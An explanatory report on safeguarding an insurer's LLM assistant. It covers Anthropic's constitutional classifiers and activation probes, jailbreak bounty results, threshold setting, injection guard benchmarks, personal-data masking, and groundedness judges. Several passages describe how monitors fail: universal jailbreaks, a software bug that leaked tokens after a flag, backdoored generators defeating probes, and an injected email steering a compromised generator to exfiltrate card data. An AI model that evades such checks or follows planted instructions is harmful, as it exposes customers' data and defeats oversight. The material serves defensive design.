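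Anthropic has published two generations of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They show the tradeoffs of turning a strict prototype into a cascade for everyday traffic.

The January 2025 generation of classifiers has been superseded, but its method of making training data is still in use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted topics and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. An LLM without safety training wrote requests and replies for each topic. The team varied these by translation and paraphrase, then added machine-generated attacks and a pool of harmless text. If the policy changed, the team could edit the list and generate new data. One classifier checked the user's input. Another checked only the output and updated its score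 at every token, so that the software could stop a reply midway.

The paper's best-known numbers come from two versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to search the prototype for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service. The later version, which used smaller models and covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations) and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a prepared set of attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, but no group of testers spent thousands of hours trying to beat it.

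In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a classifier that sees only the reply can miss harm that would be clear if it also saw the request. For example, "Yes, that will work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. They replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply alongside it, in small batches, while the generator is still writing. This used 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model now had to read the output.

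To reduce compute, the first cascade used a smaller model to read every exchange and escalate about 10% to the main classifier. The smaller model was about a third of the main classifier's size and used about a third of the compute, so the cascade needed about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute required to run the main classifier on everything. In the final system, a check on the generator's internal numbers replaces the smaller model and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges. The check itself uses almost no compute, so the total falls to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

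| System | Relative compute cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with internal check | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

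The paper's 40-fold cost reduction is relative to its own exchange classifier. Relative to the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, and some of it doesn't come from the design, since newer models and better engineering alone cut the main classifier's cost by a factor of three.

A "serious vulnerability" here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, as graded by an LLM. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a way to get all eight answers from the final system at that level of detail. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest in the table but is based on a single discovery. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 discoveries on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed four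 of the eight questions and the reward scheme between the earlier and later rounds. The figures support the claim that the final system uses far less compute and is probably no weaker than its predecessors, but they are too limited to establish how much stronger it is.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, without letting it block anything. This rate includes every flag, right or wrong, so the false alarm rate should be no more than about 0.05%. That would be at most about 500 false alarms per million requests, close to the 200 in the illustrative cascade.

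Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the failure of paid volunteers to find one doesn't rule out success by a stronger team. They also note that the work covers only one area of harm, and its results may not carry over to injections in an insurer's email.

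Both generations had faults outside the classifiers. In the 2025 programme, a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had raised an alarm, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The 2026 paper concludes that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, and recommends testing the whole path from request to reply. The insurer could do this by regularly sending a known bad message through the live assistant and checking that no more text appears in the customer's window after the classifier flags it.

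### A probe on the generator's activations

The nearly free check in Anthropic's final system is a linear probe. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful | x₁…xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here x₁…xₜ are the tokens so far and ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, which Cunningham and colleagues took from all the layers. The weights W and the constant b come from training on labelled exchanges. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any sum z to a number between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 becomes 50% and −5 becomes 0.7%.

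The team changed the training in two ways. It averaged the sums over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. (In live use, a running average does the same job and requires the software to store only one number.) It also changed how much each token counts. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open with a harmless greeting. If all tokens counted equally, the probe would learn to treat greetings as suspicious. The team therefore weighted the error at each token by

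wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged sum at token t and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A low score on a harmless opening then costs the probe almost nothing, even in an exchange that later becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal, as it should, because in live use one alarm can end the reply. Both changes reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the combination worked best.

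The probe takes little compute because it reuses activations the generator has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller of the team's two external classifiers and nearly matched the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than they did. The combination of probe and larger external classifier beat either one alone, and it beat the two external classifiers together. For escalated exchanges, the final system therefore mixes the two raw scores before converting them to a probability:

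z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the mixed score is 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 66%. The system stops the reply if that probability is above the operator's threshold.

A second check improves on the first only if it catches some of the cases the first one misses, and separate weights don't guarantee that. Both of Anthropic's external classifiers are LLMs fine-tuned on much the same data, and both judge an exchange by its text. The probe depends entirely on the generator's weights, so it lacks the independence that motivated taking checks out of the generator. But it uses different evidence, which is what the generator computed while reading the request and composing the answer. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked attack attempts by each detector's score, the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with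 each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the larger classifier's. They infer that the probe picks up signals that the external classifiers lack.

The tests cover a generator manipulated through its input text, with its weights intact and its activations still reflecting what it is processing. They don't cover a generator with a backdoor or altered weights. Tampering could change the activations along with the output, so the probe could fail at the same time as the generator. That case still needs an external classifier.

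An insurer that rents its generator through a web service normally receives only text, so it cannot probe the model's activations and must rely on its supplier to do so. If it hosts an open model, it can train its own probe, but it must train a new one whenever it replaces the generator.

### Setting the threshold

The insurer should start with the number of false alarms it can tolerate. If staff can review 50 wrongly stopped messages a week, out of 9,900 ordinary messages, the tolerable false alarm rate is about 0.5%.

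1. The engineers collect ordinary messages from the insurer's own traffic and remove any attacks.
2. They run the classifier on all of them and sort the scores.
3. They set the threshold at the score that only 0.5% of the messages exceed.
4. They run a separate set of attacks and record how many exceed the same threshold.

The sample of ordinary messages must be large. With 2,000 messages, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and a different sample could give a noticeably different threshold. Even a classifier that flags nothing in 1,000 harmless messages may have a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. If the classifier catches too few attacks at the chosen threshold, adding a second stage is usually better than lowering the threshold, which would fill the review queue with ordinary customer questions.

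The limit must also apply to the whole system, because false alarms add up across several heads as they do across separate checks. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks while the full system stayed within set limits on three collections of prompts. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their cascade's main classifier so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone, and the first stage's threshold so that it would flag the vast majority of known attacks.

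An average false alarm rate can hide a group of users who are blocked far more often than the rest. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. An insurer's customers routinely write about fires, assaults, poisonings and deaths, and a classifier trained on general chat could mistake an honest claim for unsafe content. The insurer should measure the false alarm rate separately for claims and sales questions, and adjust the threshold for claims if necessary.

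### Traffic unlike the training data

A threshold that works on one kind of traffic can fail badly on another. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes a comparison on both its own benchmark of requests and the set adapted from public data. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for the share of flags that were correct and the share of attacks caught, along with the number of texts in each set.

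| Classifier | Own benchmark: attacks caught | Own benchmark: false alarms | Public data: attacks caught | Public data: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA, 9 billion weights, with heads | 98.7% | 5.4% | 98.9% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 2.3% | 87.0% | 51% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.9% | 2.2% | 24.9% | 3.2% |

SingGuard-NSFA caught as large a share of attacks on the public data as on its own benchmark, but its false alarm rate rose sevenfold. The F1 score fell only from 96.4% to 91.2%, because two thirds of the public set are attacks and false alarms on the remaining third have little effect on the score. The harmless texts come from security benchmarks and are probably harder to tell from attacks than a customer's question. Still, flagging even 5.4% of the insurer's 9,900 ordinary messages would produce more than 530 false alarms a week. The team flagged a text whenever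 any head's score passed 0.5, and an operator would need a much higher threshold.

PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's test but 12% to 25% in Ant Group's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Ant Group's sets include risks that PromptGuard 2 is not meant to detect, such as requests for malicious code. For the public data, the team also extracted the planted text from its surroundings and presented it as a single request. Still, the gap shows that a high score on one test may not carry over to another. The smaller PromptGuard 2 also did worse outside English, with an AUC of 0.995 in English and 0.942 on machine translations of the same test into eight other languages. Chennabasappa and colleagues attribute this drop to the English-only model it was built from.

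More training data can help a classifier catch a wider range of attacks, but it often raises the false alarm rate too. Ant Group's team froze Llama Guard 3 and trained its own heads on the model's embeddings. The share of attacks caught on the team's benchmark rose from 52.5% to 94.1%, and F1 rose by 17.6 points. The false alarm rate, calculated as in the table, rose from about 2% to 23%. Llama Guard 3's embeddings evidently contained information about agent attacks that its written verdicts did not reflect, but to reduce the false alarms, an operator would have to raise the thresholds and catch fewer attacks.

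The insurer can test a classifier on its own traffic with a trial run like Anthropic's. For a month, the classifier scores live messages without blocking any, while staff read every flagged message and a random sample of the rest. The random sample will contain few attacks, if any, so the engineers should also plant test attacks written like real customer emails. They should repeat the trial when the insurer launches a new product or starts serving customers in another language. A sudden rise in flags after a storm may only be due to hundreds of customers describing damage to their homes.

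## Detecting and masking personal data

Nearly every legitimate message to the insurer contains personal data. A customer who wants a refund gives her name and policy number, and often a card number, so blocking such messages would stop most of the insurer's business. The personal-data check usually masks the data instead and lets the rest of the message through. To do this, it must find exactly where each item starts and ends, whereas a guard classifier for injection labels the text as a whole. If the check marks only part of an address, the rest still reaches the generator.

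### Patterns, entity models and language models

Presidio, an open-source framework that Microsoft originally developed, uses an analyzer to find personal data in text and an anonymizer to remove, replace, hash or encrypt it. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* (PII stands for personally identifiable information), the analyzer detects card numbers by looking for 12 to 19 digits and then applying a checksum, a calculation that most random or mistyped numbers fail. The usual checksum for cards is the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid card number gives a multiple of 10. For example, the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30. About one random number in ten passes, so the checksum removes roughly 90% of the false alarms from other long numbers, such as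 parcel-tracking codes.

However, a card number with one wrong digit also fails the checksum, so its other 15 digits stay in the text. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector that flags anything that appears from context to be a card number, valid or not, and leaves checksums to later code. The insurer could likewise flag any number that follows words such as "my card" and use the checksum only for bare strings of digits.

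Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching can't find them. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested four designs on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 items of personal data. Every design also removed the name of the CV's owner, which the system already had. Pattern matching and this rule together caught 800 items but missed all 100 names of referees. When the team added a named-entity model, a neural network that labels words as people, places or organisations, the system caught all 900. The median time rose from 0.2 to 13 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a generator call of about nine seconds. The perfect score is weak evidence of performance on real mail, because the CVs shared one layout and used only five referees' names. The insurer's assistant similarly has the name of the logged-in customer but not the name of her travel agent.

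OpenAI's Privacy Filter is an open model that covers more kinds of data. OpenAI released it on 22 April (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data (2)*, 2026). *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight categories: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model labels each token as the beginning, middle or end of a span of such data, as a complete span, or as background. A decoder then picks the highest-scoring sequence of labels in which every span that begins also ends. The operator can adjust the decoder to mark more or less text. The model runs on a laptop, so the insurer can mask messages without sending them to another company.

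Privacy Filter depends heavily on nearby words. In de Bourcy and colleagues' test on simple English sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, 57% when it came afterwards, and 32% when the number stood alone.

Some details identify a person only in combination. For example, a claim can identify a customer without a name if it says that they are the only vet on a small island and broke a wrist at a wedding in May. *CAMP* (2026) notes that pattern and entity methods struggle with such implicit identifiers. It also classes Presidio as a tool that masks each turn of a conversation separately, which is a weakness if the customer mentions the island first and the wedding three messages later.

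An LLM can rewrite the text instead. *P2Skill* (2026) describes instructions that make a model replace each identifying detail with a generic one, such as "a software firm" for an employer, and put the originals back afterwards. The instructions in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) are stricter and forbid the model to restore details that someone could use to find the person through a web search. Both approaches can remove something the generator needs, such as how the wrist was broken. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests whether a system can tell which personal details a question requires. The insurer would have to run the rewriting model on its own hardware, because otherwise the masking itself would send the data to an outside supplier. Rewriting every chat is probably excessive, but rewriting makes sense for claim files that the insurer wants to reuse as examples.

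### One message, masked and restored

Suppose the customer writes: "This is Priya Nair, policy TR-482915. I bought travel cover on Monday and cancelled on Wednesday. Please refund my card, 4111 1111 1111 1111, and tell my agent, Tom Hale."

1. A masking service, which is ordinary software between the website and the generator, runs the detectors and finds four spans.
2. It replaces them with numbered placeholders and stores the four pairs in a lookup table. The generator receives: "This is PERSON1, policy POLICY1. I bought travel cover on Monday and cancelled on Wednesday. Please refund my card, CARD1, and tell my agent, PERSON2."
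3. The generator drafts a reply: "Dear PERSON1, you cancelled within 14 days, so we can refund £84 to CARD1."
4. The output checks run on this draft. The masking service then fills in the name and the last four digits of the card, and the customer reads: "Dear Priya Nair, you cancelled within 14 days, so we can refund £84 to your card ending 1111."

Numbered placeholders let the generator distinguish the customer from her agent, which a plain "REDACTED" would not. Matching names to placeholders can still fail. In Yashwant and colleagues' scheme, a full name keeps its placeholder whether or not it is in capitals, but a first name alone gets a new one. If the customer later signs as "Priya", the generator may treat her as someone else.

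A generator may also garble a placeholder or invent one. The software in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks, and leaves anything else unresolved. *SurrogateShield* (2026) instead uses realistic stand-ins, such as "Ashley Wise" for "Sarah Chen", and restores the originals when the reply comes back. This lets the generator work with natural text, but a failed restoration is harder to notice than a leftover placeholder such as PERSON1. A customer who receives a letter addressed to Ashley Wise could also mistake it for a leak of somebody else's data.

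The masking service should keep the lookup table in its own storage, under credentials that the generator and its tools do not have. The table must stay out of the prompt, the logs, any database the assistant can query and any server on which it can run code. Each conversation needs a separate table, which the service deletes when the case closes. The service should also limit where it restores data. If it filled in placeholders in any outgoing text, a compromised generator could address an email containing CARD1 to a stranger, and the service would insert the real card number.

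### Missed spans and over-masking

Precision is the share of marked spans that really are personal data. Recall is the share of personal data that the detector marks, or 1 minus the miss rate. The customer's message contains four items to mask. Suppose the detector marks three of them and nothing else at one setting, missing Tom Hale. At a more cautious setting, it marks all four but also marks "Monday" and "Wednesday" as private dates.

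| Setting | Marked | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% | 86% |
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% | 80% |

The lenient setting has the higher F1 (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), but it sends the agent's name to the generator. The cautious setting masks the name, but it also masks the dates the generator needs to tell whether the cancellation came within 14 days. The insurer can use the cautious setting for names and account numbers and exempt purchase and cancellation dates, which don't identify anyone on their own.

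Over-masking is easy to overlook because nothing leaks. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant for a government agency that retrieves answers from masked documents. Two common Romanian words got into the list of usernames to hide, and the software masked them everywhere for eleven days. This damaged about 3,000 passages before someone noticed the fault in a retrieved text.

### Results by data type and language

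OpenAI reports an F1 score of 96% for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark. Independent scores are lower and vary greatly with the kind of text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, counted a span as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly, and found these F1 scores:

| Data type | General synthetic text | English customer support | English financial documents |
|---|---|---|---|
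| Email addresses | 97% | 98% | 66% |
| Phone numbers | 93% | 92% | 59% |
| Account numbers | 96% | 86% | 39% |
| Dates | 67% | 53% | 37% |
| Names | 78% | 39% | 80% |
| Addresses | 85% | 30% | 56% |

The customer-support column is closest to the insurer's traffic, and names and addresses score worst there. Across all data types in that column, recall was 84% but precision was only 46%, so more than half of what Privacy Filter marked did not match a labelled span. Privacy Filter still scored higher than Presidio in all four languages Uppala compared: 60% against 43% in English, 62% against 41% in French, 60% against 37% in German, and 65% against 37% in Spanish.

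The gap between languages can be much wider. Hsu and Berlin's detector caught all the English card, social-security and tax numbers on which two sets of labels agreed, but only 65% of the Hindi and Telugu ones. The threshold used wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of chatbot conversations for each category. A larger model from NVIDIA caught 66% in English and 41% in Hindi.

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. When any overlap with the correct span counted as a match, F1 scores were 20% for Presidio, 51% for Privacy Filter and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two LLMs tested scored highest in every language. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, which include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, while Claude found 77%. This gap matters to insurers because their claims are full of medical details.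 Vats and colleagues caution that synthetic text may state such details more plainly than people do.

When Vats and colleagues required exact span boundaries, Privacy Filter's score fell from 51% to 17%, while Claude's fell only from 64% to 60%. A span that is slightly too long hides an extra word, but one that is too short leaves part of a name or address visible, so the insurer should examine boundary errors before dismissing them.

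Some low scores reflect disagreement about what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin's detector caught 92% of social-security numbers in one benchmark when scored against their own labels, but the same output scored 24% against the original labels. The original labels often included numbers that nothing in the sentence identified as social-security numbers. *PIIBench* (2026) reports that Presidio found none of 23 card numbers, although it has a recogniser for them. This might be because the numbers were synthetic and failed the checksum.

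A test on a few hundred of the insurer's messages, labelled by its own rules, would avoid such disputes, and the same messages could serve as training data. When De Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned Privacy Filter on a tenth of the training texts from a set of medical and legal questions, its token-level F1 rose from 55% to 96%. Part of the gain probably came from learning the set's unusual rule that only data about the person asking counts as personal data.

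### Inputs, documents, outputs and tool calls

Masking the customer's message protects the most, because the generator, its supplier and the logs all receive placeholders. The attached email needs to be masked with the same lookup table, so that Tom Hale is PERSON2 in both texts.

The insurer can mask stored documents once, before the assistant searches them. Policy wordings contain little personal data, but old support cases contain a lot, and nobody needs to restore it after masking. *RAGAL*'s developers made 64,701 replacements across 81% of their support tickets, and their assistant's answers improved. It stopped copying a past beneficiary's details into new replies because the retrieved text contained placeholders instead.

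An output check is most useful just before restoration. At that point the draft should contain placeholders instead of personal data, so any name or card number means an earlier check missed something, a document went in unmasked, or the generator recalled or invented the data. After restoration, the check would have to work out which names belong to the customer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) also applies such checks to the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which an operator may store even if customers never read it.

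Tool calls need real data at some point. For the refund, the generator can pass a case number to the payment software, which takes the card number from the billing record, so the generator never handles it. If a call must include a placeholder, the masking service restores the real value just before the rule layer checks the call. The service must also mask the results of tool calls, because a policy lookup that returns the customer's full name and address would otherwise undo the masking of her message.

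### If the generator is compromised later

Suppose an instruction in the travel agent's email gets past the guard classifier, and the generator follows it and tries to send the customer's card number to a stranger. The generator can send only the text CARD1 because it never received the number. This protection depends only on what the generator received, so it also holds if the generator has a backdoor or someone steals the supplier's logs.

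Masking does not protect personal data that the detectors missed, or details that together identify the customer. It also fails if the assistant can query unmasked customer records. It protects only confidentiality, so the rule layer must still check who gets the refund.

An output check alone guarantees much less. By the time it runs, the generator and its supplier already have the data, and the logs may contain it too. It cannot stop data that leaves through a tool call it does not examine. It also has to recognise the data in whatever form the generator writes it. De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter's recall fell to 63% on one kind of unusually formatted text. A compromised generator may deliberately write a card number in an odd form, which an uncompromised one rarely does.

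## Scoring answers for groundedness and policy with a judge model

A reply can promise the customer something the policy doesn't offer even when every name and card number is masked. The insurer's judge is meant to catch such promises, along with replies that break the insurer's own rules about what the assistant may tell customers.

Newer generators still need this check. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 public leaderboard of document summaries. On it, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates (roughly, the share of summaries with unsupported content) of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than any of them, at 5.6%.

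### A draft with one unsupported claim

Suppose the generator drafts this reply (the wording and scores are illustrative): "You can cancel within 14 days of buying and get a full refund. You paid £84. We will refund the card you paid with. The money will arrive within three working days."

1. An LLM splits the draft into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "The money" becomes "the refund of the customer's premium".
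2. Search software finds the passages closest to each claim in the documents the generator received.
3. A model compares each claim with its passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or don't mention it.
4. Fixed code combines the verdicts into a result for the whole draft.

| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling within 14 days brings a full refund | Clause 4: full refund within 14 days | Supported | 0.97 |
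| The customer paid £84 | Billing record: £84.00 | Supported | 0.99 |
| The refund goes to the card that paid | Clause 5: refunds go to the original payment method | Supported | 0.94 |
| The refund arrives within three working days | Clause 5, which gives no time limit | Absent | 0.08 |

The claim about three working days may well be true, but the generator didn't get it from the documents. If clause 5 had specified ten working days, the verdict would be "contradicted". Engineers should record the two verdicts separately, because a contradiction usually means the generator misread a passage, while an absent claim means it filled a gap from its training data or the search failed to fetch the right document.

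Whether this draft goes out depends on how the verdicts are combined. Three of the four claims have support, so a simple average gives 75 out of 100, and the draft would pass even at the strictest of Cloudera's default thresholds. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the whole answer its most severe label. "Contradicted" outranks "not mentioned", and either one makes the answer unfaithful. The draft fails by that rule, which is right for a reply about money, because the three correct claims don't help a customer who is relying on the fourth.

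However, the strict rule increases false alarms. If the judge wrongly rejects 11% of supported claims, which is realistic for current models, and its mistakes are independent, an entirely correct reply with four claims passes only 63% of the time (0.89⁴). The insurer can reduce false alarms by not scoring sentences that need no source, such as greetings, and by sending rejected claims to a better model before acting on them.

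Splitting and matching can also go wrong. "If you haven't travelled yet, you can get a full refund" changes meaning if the splitter drops the condition. The search may miss the relevant clause, making a supported claim look unsupported. Giving the judge the whole conversation and every source doesn't solve these problems. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,913 Japanese claims and found that scores dropped when the models had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. For all four open models, scores also dropped when the prompt included the question and the response containing the claim. Self-contained claims with a few well-chosen passages are therefore a better input than the whole conversation.

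GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, splits a claim into parts and checks each one. On news summaries of several sentences, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models caught 21 when checking each summary whole. GauntletScore also uses more than one model, so splitting doesn't explain the entire gain. On claims from Wikipedia, the same approach was too strict. It accepted 71% of supported claims, while the single model accepted 88%, and it often rejected fair paraphrases.

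### Small entailment models and general LLM judges

Either an entailment model, which is a network trained to estimate whether a passage supports a statement, or a general LLM with suitable instructions can make the comparison in step 3. Small entailment models have been nearly as accurate as large LLMs for some time. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a comparison on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck, a small entailment model, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims) of 82.7%, while GPT-4o had 84.0% but was slower and more expensive.

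The main public benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labelled test claims from 11 datasets. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. On 15 November 2026, decision models from five companies held the top five places, with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. GauntletScore's own result is 79.51%, plus or minus about one point, so it is level with the leaders.

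Such close averages conceal different habits. GauntletScore puts every claim to two commercial decision models and consults a general-purpose LLM unless both confidently find support. Hobbs and Hinson also ran each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 10.5% | 32.2% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 11.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |
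| General-purpose LLM | 20.3% | 20.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore, using all three | 17.5% | 22.5% | 80.0% |

The decision models let through about a third of the unsupported claims, and the general LLM about a fifth. Part of this gap may come from the threshold, which was 0.5 for every model. An insurer that fears false promises more than delays could raise the threshold for the decision models.

Results also depend heavily on the data. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that a larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion weights, had an AUC of 83% on one set of questions and answers and 63% on another, where 50% is chance. Small models are especially weak on long documents. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights had an F1 of 73% when the source was under 1,000 characters and 50% when it was over 5,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general LLM since superseded,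 fell only from 71% to 62%. A travel policy is much longer than 5,000 characters, so the quality of the passage search matters more to the insurer if it picks a small model.

Using a larger model doesn't always improve hallucination detection. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) describes detectors that use the activations of a separate open model. The best AUC on the RAGTruth benchmark ranged only from 81.4% to 83.7% across seven such models, although the largest had 18 times as many weights as the smallest.

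*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) instead alters answers by increasing amounts and checks whether the scores fall accordingly. When an LLM split the answers into sentences for an entailment model to score, the scores had a correlation of −0.82 with the amount of alteration, where −1 would be perfect. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of −0.63. But the splitter had 12 billion weights and the judge 4 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

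Some of the remaining error comes from the human labels. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators were correct about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed, so the benchmark uses up to six votes per sentence. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a second labelling of 408 examples from RAGTruth raised the number of passages marked as unsupported from 86 to 865. A detector scored against the old labels would have been marked wrong for flagging real errors that the first labelling missed.

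Invented errors also make misleading tests. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 99.6% on a benchmark whose wrong answers an LLM had written on request, but about 67% on two sets of naturally occurring mistakes. The insurer should test its judge on mistakes its own generator has made, even if collecting 100 of them takes weeks.

Small models cost less, but the savings vary widely. *InFi-Check* (2026) puts its fine-tuned checker at a third to a sixth of the cost of closed LLMs, but checking a long claim against a long document took 34 to 38 seconds, compared with about 50 for the LLMs. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which splits peer-review comments into premises, matched GPT-5.5's judgement of whole comments at about half the cost. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a panel of ten open models with 4 to 9 billion weights each, which scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy than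 a leading LLM at about 1/64 of the price.

The insurer could combine the two in a cascade, with the small model approving only the claims it is confident about. In GauntletScore's full test, 98.7% of the claims that both decision models confidently approved were supported, compared with 78% of all claims. Those approvals covered only a fifth of the claims, so the general LLM still had to read the rest. The savings may be larger for the insurer if most of its replies closely repeat the policy wording, but it would need a trial to find out.

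### Grounded answers that are false

A judge that compares the draft with the supplied documents doesn't check whether the documents are right. Suppose the insurer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but an old leaflet stays in the document store. If the generator tells a customer she has 30 days, the judge finds that period in the leaflet and gives the draft a perfect score. The judge will also score a false claims number as grounded if somebody plants a document containing it in the store.

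Information outside the documents causes similar trouble. *LLM as a Judge*, by Burton, Shala and Das, describes a test by the security company Trend Micro in which GPT-4 judged a reply that recommended installing a Python package that doesn't exist. GPT-4 failed to flag the error, although its instructions described this kind of mistake. The team's solution was to have an LLM extract the package names and code look each one up in the official registry. The insurer can check phone numbers, web addresses and clause numbers the same way, using lists that can't be changed through the document store.

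Checking everything against outside sources would be expensive. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that fact-checking an article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web searches costs 17.9 cents, 13 times as much as writing it. An insurer would do better to check each document once, when it enters the store, and to give it an owner and an expiry date.

An answer can also mislead even when every claim in it is true and grounded. Clause 4 may support "You can cancel within 14 days and get a full refund", while clause 6 excludes customers who have already travelled. Checking the answer claim by claim cannot reveal that omission, so the judge needs a separate question, such as "Which exceptions in these clauses apply to this customer, and does the reply mention them?"

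### A validator for building-regulation questions

A rule about what an assistant may recommend can catch some harmful answers that groundedness scoring would approve. *LLM Firewall Using Validator Agent for Prevention Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Podpora, Baranowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish assistant for energy auditors that answers questions about the EU's directive on the energy performance of buildings. Its generator and validator both run on the organisation's own hardware.

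The validator began as a formatting tool. The generator often added stray text to its structured output or left out commas and quotation marks, so the team had a second agent correct the structure and check relevance and company policy. In the later version, the generator drafts an answer from the five passages that best match the user's question. Code checks the draft's structure and applies fixed rules about forbidden terms and confidential data. An LLM with security instructions then looks for signs of injection, leaked data, toxic content and policy breaches. The validator allows the draft, modifies it or replaces it with a safe message.

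Its policies forbid recommending anything that violates building regulations or saves money by reducing safety. The answer must also separate legal requirements from optional advice. In one of the team's scenarios, an attacker adds a document to the store that presents a dangerous practice as expert advice, and the generator repeats it. A groundedness judge would find the answer fully supported by the planted document. The validator should stop the answer because it conflicts with the building rules, which come from a different source.

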